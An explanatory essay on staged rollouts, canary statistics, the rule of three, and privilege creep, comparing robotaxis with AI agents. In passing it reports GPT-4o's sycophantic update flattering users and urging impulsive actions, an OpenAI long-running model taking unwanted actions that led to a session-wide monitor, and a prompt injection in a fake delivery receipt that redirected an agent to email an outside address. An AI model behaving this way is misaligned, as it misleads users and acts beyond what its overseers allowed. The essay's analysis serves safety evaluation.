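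A larger control group shortens the wait. With 5% of users in the canary and 95% in the control group, the canary needs about 161,000 sessions. If the product has 200,000 sessions a day, the canary gets 10,000 of them and reaches that number in 16 days. A company whose staff run 1,000 agent sessions a day, split equally between the two groups, would need 470 days. A large vendor can therefore detect a doubling that most of its customers could not detect in their own data.

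Large effects are much easier to detect. If failures rise from 1% to 20%, the formula gives a sample size of fewer than 40 sessions per group. The formula is crude for samples this small, but a busy product would collect enough data within minutes.

The calculation also assumes sessions are independent. As with the repeated attacks on auto mode, a team learns less from ten thousand sessions by 100 heavy users than from ten thousand sessions by different people.

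In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures before they occurred. They estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each query in a small set, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts could warn a company that its beta test was too small, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Beta-test data can make the two more alike, but Jones and colleagues note that these data don't account for changes in use over time.

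### What a small group misses

Some harms appear only after the canary has ended. Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. For a web page, that is a few seconds. For an agent, it may be all night, and if the agent damages a backup, the damage may go unnoticed until someone needs the backup months later.

Someone who discovers how to hijack an agent during a 1% rollout has a reason to wait, because there are few victims to choose from and using the method early gives the vendor time to fix the weakness. An early rollout stage without incidents is therefore poor evidence about deliberate attacks. Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts have a similar limit, since they cover only attackers who do not adapt. Paying a red team to attack the system avoids the problem of delayed attacks because its members have no reason to wait.

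Early users can also differ from later ones. According to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*, riders who wanted freeway trips had to select them in the app. People who volunteer for a new feature may understand it better or forgive more of its mistakes. Opt-in previews, such as the one for Claude Code's auto mode, are open to this bias, which selecting users at random avoids.

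Other failures appear only under heavy load or when many units are deployed. Google describes a service that wrote debugging information whenever a request to another system failed. Writing it took more work than handling a normal response, so under heavy load the service fell further behind, more requests failed, and it eventually stopped altogether. A canary under light load would have looked fine. Thousands of agents retrying the same overloaded database could cause a similar collapse. The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets during the 2025 power cut were a nuisance partly because there were so many.

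The canary and control groups may also share files or databases. If a canary agent corrupts a file that a control agent then reads, both do badly and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well as a comparison with the control group.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A rollout with many users can still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

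OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update reached users. The update did well on most of the company's standard tests and then in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

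The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of feedback it had trained the model to earn. Because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, training could make the model more sycophantic and also improve its A/B test results. Testing many more users would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without showing whether it had become sycophantic.

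The full rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Although the rollback was quick, a very large number of people could have used the update before it ended, and restoring the old model could not undo any decisions they had made on the updated model's advice.

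The harm from sycophancy can also take time to appear, since a person may enjoy a week of agreement and regret it after six months. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers aren't representative, but they can describe a problem that nobody had thought to measure.

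### Claude Code and a long-running OpenAI model

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code that Anthropic reversed or repaired in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks. It restored the old default on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the change cleared reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced coding quality, and removed it four days later.

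Each change affected a different part of Claude Code's traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Google's advice to run one canary at a time should prevent this confusion. Internal use and testing did not initially reproduce the problems, partly because unrelated experiments interfered.

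Anthropic probably had enough traffic to detect the damage. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 67%, detecting the drop takes only about 3,800 tasks in each group. Judging whether a task went well is harder, since a session can end normally and still produce bad code. Anthropic found the effect of the short-answer instruction only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

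The company promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at one stage for a while before going further. It also said more of its staff would use the same version as customers. These measures should help detect poor quality, which users notice and report. They may help less with an agent that exceeds its authority, because a user who gets the right result may never learn which files the agent read to produce it.

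OpenAI paused access to another agent at an earlier stage, during limited, monitored use inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model, which was designed to work alone for long periods, took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that evaluates the whole course of a session, and then restored limited access.

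This small stage worked because staff could recognise the unwanted actions and withdraw access before more people had the model. They didn't need a control group, since a single serious violation was reason enough to stop. But OpenAI does not say how many sessions it monitored, so readers can't estimate from this episode how often the model misbehaved.

### Why more riders do not test new roads

Robotaxi companies usually put specialists in the cars first, then employees, invited riders and finally the public. Waymo (2018) first offered its Waymo One service to hundreds of early riders, with trained drivers supervising. In Los Angeles, Waymo (2024) invited residents to try the cars and reported over 15,000 driverless rides before it began admitting more than 50,000 people from a waitlist.

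These early stages are too small to measure crash rates. If the Los Angeles rides averaged five miles, they covered 75,000 miles. A human driver who averaged 4 injury crashes per million miles would average 0.3 over that distance, so a record of no injury crashes would not show whether the robotaxis were safer than that driver or just as safe.

A new city also lacks a proper control group. Waymo can compare old and new software on the same streets, but when it enters a city it has no earlier service to use as a baseline. It has to use human drivers or its own results elsewhere, and both comparisons introduce other differences.

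Opening the service to more people mainly tests how it copes with passengers and demand. Members of the public may leave a door open, choose awkward pick-up points or all want to leave a stadium at once. They may also travel at different hours and to different parts of the service area, which changes the mix of driving somewhat. But city rides, however many, don't test how the cars handle a freeway. A rollout first tests a new road when cars start driving on it, regardless of who is inside.

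Even then, ordinary trips may include few difficult events, as Waymo found on freeways. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* gives the company's figure of more than 10,000 trips through construction zones each day, without separating freeways from other roads. If the cars mishandled one in 100,000 of these trips, a hypothetical rate, the fleet would average one failure about every ten days. A pilot with 100 such trips a day would average one failure in almost three years and could easily finish without any.

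After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, Kelety reported. Returning to that stage was sensible because the system still faces the difficult road, but a specialist has a chance to take over.

To gather evidence about an agent's write access, a vendor could likewise enable it for a few users, keep the approval prompts on, and count how often the users refuse an action. This resembles testing a robotaxi with a specialist on board, except that the users are much less attentive. Most participants in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command, so a count of refusals could miss most dangerous actions.

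### When rollout data justify an expansion

Staged rollouts expose real people to a system whose faults are still unknown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that relying on staged rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. This objection is weak when the worst result is a failed request that the user can repeat. It is much stronger when the first failure could injure someone or leak a customer list, and stronger still when the victim, such as a pedestrian, never agreed to take part.

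Rollout data are good evidence about harms that are frequent enough to appear in the planned sample, visible before the stage ends, and reversible. The canary also needs to use the new permission in roughly the conditions later users will face.

The team should set its limit before any results arrive, as Waymo does with its targets, and decide how long each stage will last. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant difference produces false alarms more often than the nominal 5% of the time. An unnecessary pause is usually tolerable, but widening the release on the first good day is more dangerous.

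Which changes need a canary also matters. Google once gave an almost trivial checklist to low-risk launches, such as a feature with no new server program and less than 10% extra traffic. That may be reasonable for a web service, where the main worry is an outage. But under the same conditions, an agent could be given the production database password with little review, because that change adds no server program and little traffic.

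In the package example, a rollout would provide good evidence about failed installations and broken builds, because these are common, show up within minutes, and a developer can usually undo them. It would provide poor evidence about malicious packages that steal passwords, because such packages are rare, the theft may stay hidden, and the attacker can wait. Before widening the feature based on the rollout, the vendor would also need to test for password theft with deliberate attacks or keep passwords out of the agent's reach during installations.

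## What a record without incidents proves

After a staged rollout ends, the new setting stays on and the company keeps learning from ordinary use. If months pass without an incident, the record only limits how common the harm can be, though people may take it as proof of safety. The limit depends on how much relevant operation the record contains.

### The rule of three

Suppose every session, trip or mile has the same probability *p* of causing a certain harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

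(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, an agent with 300 clean sessions could still be causing harm in as many as 1 session out of 100, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean sessions.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of observing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

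In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

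If the record includes one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles. Proving that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

That figure depends heavily on how small an improvement the test has to detect. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, then by an exact calculation, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that the cars were safer. Waymo has now driven almost half that distance without a human driver. But it drove those miles after opening its service to the public, so Kalra and Paddock are still right in their main conclusion that a company cannot establish a low death rate by test driving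 before release.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem long before robotaxis. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses computers in aircraft, which were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By comparison, the American road death rate in 2013 was about 270 deaths per billion hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

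Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure require observing a billion such hours first.

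Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time to the first failure is over a million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

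Finding and fixing faults during the test improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini found that, for one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures to only 3.6 times its earlier value. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

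Robotaxis and office agents do not have to meet the aircraft standard, so these results do not make testing them hopeless. But proving an incident rate ten times lower takes about ten times as much operation without incidents. For the rarest and worst harms, it soon becomes impractical to gather enough evidence from operation alone.

### Adding what was known before

A company usually starts with some evidence about its system from simulations, closed-course tests and hazard analyses. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with a record of operation. The analyst first describes how likely each failure rate is with a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the operating record. But nobody can honestly specify a complete prior for the death rate of a new robotaxi.

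Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and makes no other claim. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Earlier versions of the method assumed a test without failures, which suits a nuclear protection system. The 2020 paper extends the method to tests in which some failures occur, as they will with cars.

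For a clean record, the worst case has a simple form. Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, and wants to know whether it is below some higher limit *p*. The least favourable prior places all of the confidence *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, where clean miles do the least to rule it out. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

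*θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)].

The table applies this to Kalra and Paddock's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The prior confidence levels are invented.

| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
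| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 90% confident at the start needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. This supports the conclusion of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that the method can reduce the required testing to a feasible distance when prior confidence is already fairly high. Starting at 50% saves no miles. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles, so the result depends entirely on whether there are good grounds for that prior.

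A short run of past successes does little to justify a company's prior, as Littlewood and Strigini show. If a development process has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Waymo's published comparison shows fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in each of the five metropolitan areas it covers. Counting those as five successes gives 6/7, or about 86%, for a sixth area.

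That is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary American city, because the streets are similar and the company tests there first. But it may be too optimistic for a city with heavy snow, because Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

### New roads in an old record

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety after an expansion because it may include very little of the new kind of operation. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a certain kind of serious crash, and 4 million of those miles were on freeways. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 crashes per 100 million miles overall, but 3 divided by 4 million, or 75 per 100 million miles, for freeways alone, which is 50 times higher. If a share *f* of the clean miles took place under the new conditions, the bound for those conditions is 1/*f* times the overall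 one.

Splitting the record further weakens the bounds. Five cities, two types of road, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 60 combinations. Spread evenly, 200 million miles would give each combination about 3.3 million, for a bound of 90 crashes per 100 million miles. A real fleet would have driven far fewer miles in the rarest combinations.

Treating every combination as a new system is too strict, since the same software drives in all of them. An engineering argument can justify counting some of the old miles. Suppose tests and analysis show that this kind of crash is at most five times as frequent per mile on freeways as on city streets. A freeway rate above 7 per 100 million miles would then imply a city rate high enough to make 196 million clean city miles very unlikely. The upper bound on the freeway rate therefore falls from 75 to about 7. The old miles are relevant because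 of the factor of five, which has to come from evidence other than the clean record.

Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that engineers could supply such a factor for software. They wrote that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment against another. Comparing environments is somewhat easier for driving, because engineers can measure speed, stopping distance and traffic. Connecting an agent to a second database is closer to the problem Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, because the two databases may look alike to the agent's owner but differ in a detail that causes a failure.

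### Software updates and old miles

A software update raises a similar question even when the cars stay on the same streets. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) leaves out the company's first driverless trips in Austin because both the vehicle and the ODD had changed since 2015. Its simulations used the software running at the time of each event, so the results mainly describe the system as it was in 2019. Rerunning the events on newer software could have misled readers, since engineers had already used those events to improve the software.

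Waymo's current comparison combines all releases. Waymo says on its data page that dividing the miles would reduce statistical power, and that recent driving makes up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It also points out that safety researchers group different manufacturers' products when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating how Waymo has affected road safety so far, but it provides weaker evidence about a release that went out last week.

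A strict analyst would restart the mile count after every update. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had passed 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million more in the following three months. If the whole fleet had run a single release for that quarter and a certain harm had never occurred, the upper bound on the rate of that harm would be 6 per 100 million miles. That is more than five times the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, so under this rule no single release could accumulate enough miles to prove a low death rate.

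A company that restarts its mileage count after every update ignores how much of the system stays the same, but one that carries every mile forward assumes that no update makes anything worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a faulty repair could make a program less reliable than before, with no limit on how much less. They thought the only way to become confident that a repair had added no new fault was to run the program for a long time afterwards. Testing each release on a fixed set of scenarios gives a company some reason to count miles from earlier releases, at least for the situations in the set.

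### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has published the largest record of driverless operation. Its September 2026 comparison covers more than 270 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. The record includes serious crashes, so the rule of three applies only to parts of it.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated vehicles. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It compares the number of vehicles in crashes per mile, because counting crashes would make the human rate look too low beside Waymo's. A collision between two human-driven cars would count once, the same as a collision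 involving one car from Waymo's much smaller fleet.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes, calculated from the reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | About 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | About 3 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The injury and airbag results rest on dozens of crashes, and the serious-injury result compares about three observed crashes with about 58 expected. The injury result also depends on Waymo's upward adjustment of the human benchmark, made because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% below it.

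Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for the comparison to support a statistical conclusion about deaths, so it includes them in the serious-injury category and does not show them separately. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance. That national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and other kinds of vehicle, but it shows how much a single fatal crash would change the result.

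Results for individual cities are weaker too. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning that it had none. For the 67.1 million miles driven in Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, the bound after 21.1 million miles is 0.14, which is too close to the human rate of 0.17 to rely on. In Atlanta, the bound after 8.6 million miles is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had the same record.

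Several peer-reviewed studies support the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the first 7.14 million miles with human benchmarks and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. At 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* was the first such study to reach statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. It found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse. Reviewers assessed the method and those earlier data, but not the September 2026 figures.

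The rise from 0.41 to 0.67 does not show that the cars became less safe. Waymo changed its method in two ways between the two figures, according to its release notes (2025). It began to count injuries of unknown severity, which raises its own rate, and it adjusted the benchmark to account for where its cars drive. The mix of cities also changed.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with humans driving recent car models, which have better safety features, the reduction was still 90%. Waymo collaborated on the study, so it is not fully independent.

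Quartz reports that analysts have pointed out that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Neither objection undermines the results for ordinary injuries in the five areas, but both limit what the record can support beyond that. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. They cannot as easily check for crashes that a stopped robotaxi contributes to without touching anyone, because the comparison leaves these out. It must exclude them because police data also omit human drivers' cars that contribute to a crash without contact.

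The breakdown by type of crash matters most for expansion. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Freeways have no ordinary intersections, and a front-to-rear crash at freeway speed can be severe. An 82% reduction on city streets is therefore a poor forecast for freeways, even if the car handles each type of crash equally well in both places. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison and plans to publish one when it has enough.

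### Counting agent sessions

The rule of three works for AI agents as well, but it assumes independent sessions, and sessions from the same team tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data. With *m* sessions in each group and a correlation *ρ* between sessions in the same group, *n* sessions are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Suppose 100 teams each run 1,000 clean sessions, and *ρ* is only 0.01. The 100,000 sessions are then worth about 9,100, and the bound weakens from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 3,000. A clean record gives no direct estimate of *ρ* for the harm in question, because the harm has never occurred. A company would have to estimate it from milder errors or assume a value.

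Outsiders can seldom apply this correction because companies rarely publish exposure. Waymo gives its miles for each city, but neither Anthropic's study of real sessions nor OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives a total number of sessions. Even a total would be too broad for most purposes. If only a tenth of 100,000 sessions had write access to a database, only 10,000 sessions risked deleting data, and the bound is ten times weaker than one calculated from the total.

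Agents have one clear advantage over cars, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. It could complete 100,000 test sessions in a night, with no passengers at risk. These sessions count towards a bound on the failure rate in real use only if the test tasks statistically resemble real ones, as Littlewood and Strigini required of any operational test. Butler and Finelli also noted that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. For an agent that edits hundreds of files overnight, judging the work may well be the slowest part of the test.

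### Harm that nobody notices

The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If a robotaxi hits another car, its sensors record the contact and the company has to report it, but an agent's overstep can easily go unnoticed when the task turns out well.

Suppose people detect a fraction *d* of harms. The chance that a session produces a detected harm is then *pd* instead of *p*. A record with no detected harm has the probability (1 − *pd*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% gives

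*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

With perfect detection, 100,000 sessions without an incident support an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1 in 33,000. If people notice only 20% of harms, the bound weakens to about 1 in 6,700, the same as for 20,000 sessions with perfect detection. If only a tenth of the sessions also had the relevant access, it weakens to about 1 in 670. Correcting for similarity between sessions would weaken it further.

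Waymo's adjustment for unreported human crashes follows the same logic, with *d* at 68%. NHTSA estimated that figure from surveys and insurance records. No comparable figure exists for most kinds of agent error, and *d* probably differs greatly between them. For example, people will complain within the hour if an agent deletes an orders table, but may never notice that it copied a customer list.

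A company can measure *d* for some harms by running sessions in which an agent makes a planted, harmless overstep and counting how many its users or monitors report. The nearest published example is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which participants stopped 13.6% of the commands before they ran. The experiment didn't measure whether people notice damage afterwards, so the figure only illustrates how low detection could be. If users noticed real harms at that rate and nothing else detected them, 100,000 clean sessions would support an upper bound of about 1 harm in 4,500 sessions.

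Planted cases can also lead to an overestimate of *d*, because testers can only plant harms they have thought of, and monitors may detect those well but miss unfamiliar ones. A cautious company would calculate the bound with a value of *d* near the bottom of the plausible range.

### What clean operation adds to other evidence

Robotaxi developers might reply that nobody sensible relies on a clean record alone. Favarò and colleagues describe operation as confirming estimates that a company made for a specific ODD before release. To study deaths without waiting for them, Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. A long enough road record can reveal new kinds of crash that a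 robotaxi might cause, which a simulation of past crashes cannot.

The reply is right, and it is possible to calculate how much the record adds. Suppose an agent's configuration is either safe, causing a certain harm once in a million sessions, or unsafe, causing it once in 10,000. Each clean session is slightly more likely if the configuration is safe. After *n* sessions with detection rate *d*, the odds that it is safe have grown by a factor of about

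*e*^[(*p*(unsafe) − *p*(safe)) × *nd*].

With 100,000 clean sessions and 20% detection, the factor is about 7. A reviewer who was 80% confident after earlier tests would now be about 97% confident, and one who started at 50% would reach 88%. The gain is substantial, and larger than Littlewood and Strigini expected from combining evidence, because they were concerned with much rarer failures.

Better detection strengthens the evidence more than the simple bound suggests. If people noticed every harm, the same sessions would multiply the odds that the configuration is safe by about 20,000, enough to convince almost anyone. But if the unsafe configuration caused the harm only once in a million sessions, and the safe one never did, the factor at 20% detection would be 1.02, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the record.

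An expansion reduces the factor in the same way, because only sessions under the new conditions are direct evidence about them. Suppose the agent gains write access and completes 2,000 clean sessions with it. With 20% detection, as in the original example, the odds grow by only 4%, and a reviewer's confidence rises from 80% to just under 81%. The decision then has to rest almost entirely on other evidence, such as tests on a copy of the database and proof that the company can restore the database from a backup.

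## How small expansions add up

An AI agent's operating envelope usually expands through a series of small changes. Someone might connect a tool in March, save an allow rule in April and let the agent work overnight from May, and each change looks too small to need its own test. Scope creep is the growth of an operating envelope through steps that nobody assessed as a whole. It can happen because people add permissions without removing old ones, because reviewers compare each change only with the previous version, or because people use the same permissions more often and for riskier work.

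### Permissions that never expire

Security engineers call the build-up of old permissions privilege creep. *Pincer* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can access, attributes it to users who grant permissions, perhaps under a deadline, and rarely revoke them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents and finds that most let users edit or withdraw permissions they granted earlier. But users have to remember to do this, and an unused permission causes no trouble that would remind them.

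Changing tasks also encourage people to give an agent too much access at the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but a common type of broad access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer for this task, but the next task may involve repairing code and the one after that another repository, and the broad token saves the user from granting new access each time.

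Parkinson and colleagues also cite two measurements of excess access. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. These figures are not specific to AI agents, but agents often work through the same accounts.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to count the access an agent keeps after finishing with it. The method divides a job into steps and compares the capabilities each step needs with those the agent could use at that step. Each unneeded capability counts as one "capability-step" for every step at which it is available.

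For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, using a different capability for each. If it has all three capabilities throughout, two are unneeded at each step, for a total of six unneeded capability-steps. If it gains each capability when it first needs it and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. These three are privilege creep because the capabilities are left over from earlier steps. The first total includes the same three, plus three for capabilities the agent had before it needed them.

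Yu and colleagues applied four permission policies to 12 workflows, divided equally among storage, communication and cloud operations. Each workflow had four to seven steps. The table gives the averages.

| Permission policy | Unneeded capability-steps | Left over after last use | Capabilities available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the workflow's domain | 117.3 | 13 | 22.3 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
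| Added when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Only what the current step needs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with fewer permissions and adding more later removed almost 90% of the unneeded access, but none of the leftover access. A team could therefore approve each new permission carefully and still have as much privilege creep as a team that granted everything on the first day.

The averages follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Each step needs one capability that no other step uses, so if nothing expires, a workflow of *T* steps has *T*(*T* − 1)/2 leftover capability-steps. That is 6 for four steps and 21 for seven, and an even mix of lengths from four to seven steps averages exactly 13. The replay checks that the counting method works. It also illustrates how quickly leftovers can accumulate, since a 20-step job of the same kind would have 190.

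The researchers also let a small language model, Qwen2 7B, choose the actions in one simulated email task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. It tried to do so in all 12 runs that included the receipt. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. But the three runs under each policy had identical sequences of actions, so the result is closer to one demonstration per policy than to a measured success rate.

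*CreepScope* replays controlled workflows and does not measure real deployments. Yu and colleagues say their replay demonstrates "possibility and measurement, not prevalence". *CreepScope*'s strictest policy also depends on knowing in advance exactly what each step needs, which a real product would have to work out.

Removing a permission may not be enough if the agent has already used it. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information an agent has read stays in its working context after the agent loses access to the source. An agent that read customer records in the morning may still be able to leak them in the afternoon, when it has only a web browser.

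### What Claude Code users have allowed

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one covering programs such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether "users" here means all active users or only those with a rule, so the share of rule-writers who allowed almost anything could be nearly all or about half.

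The growing share fits the idea that permissions accumulate, but it doesn't directly measure privilege creep. Someone who writes one rule and never deletes it counts from then on, so the share tends to rise even if people write rules at a steady pace. The figures also don't include the age of the rules or how many people still need them.

*Pincer* argues that auto mode leaves privilege creep unresolved. According to Anthropic, the broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again when the user switches to another mode, even if the user has forgotten them.

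People also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the change of default, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

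Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with new users checking actions beforehand and experienced users letting it work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

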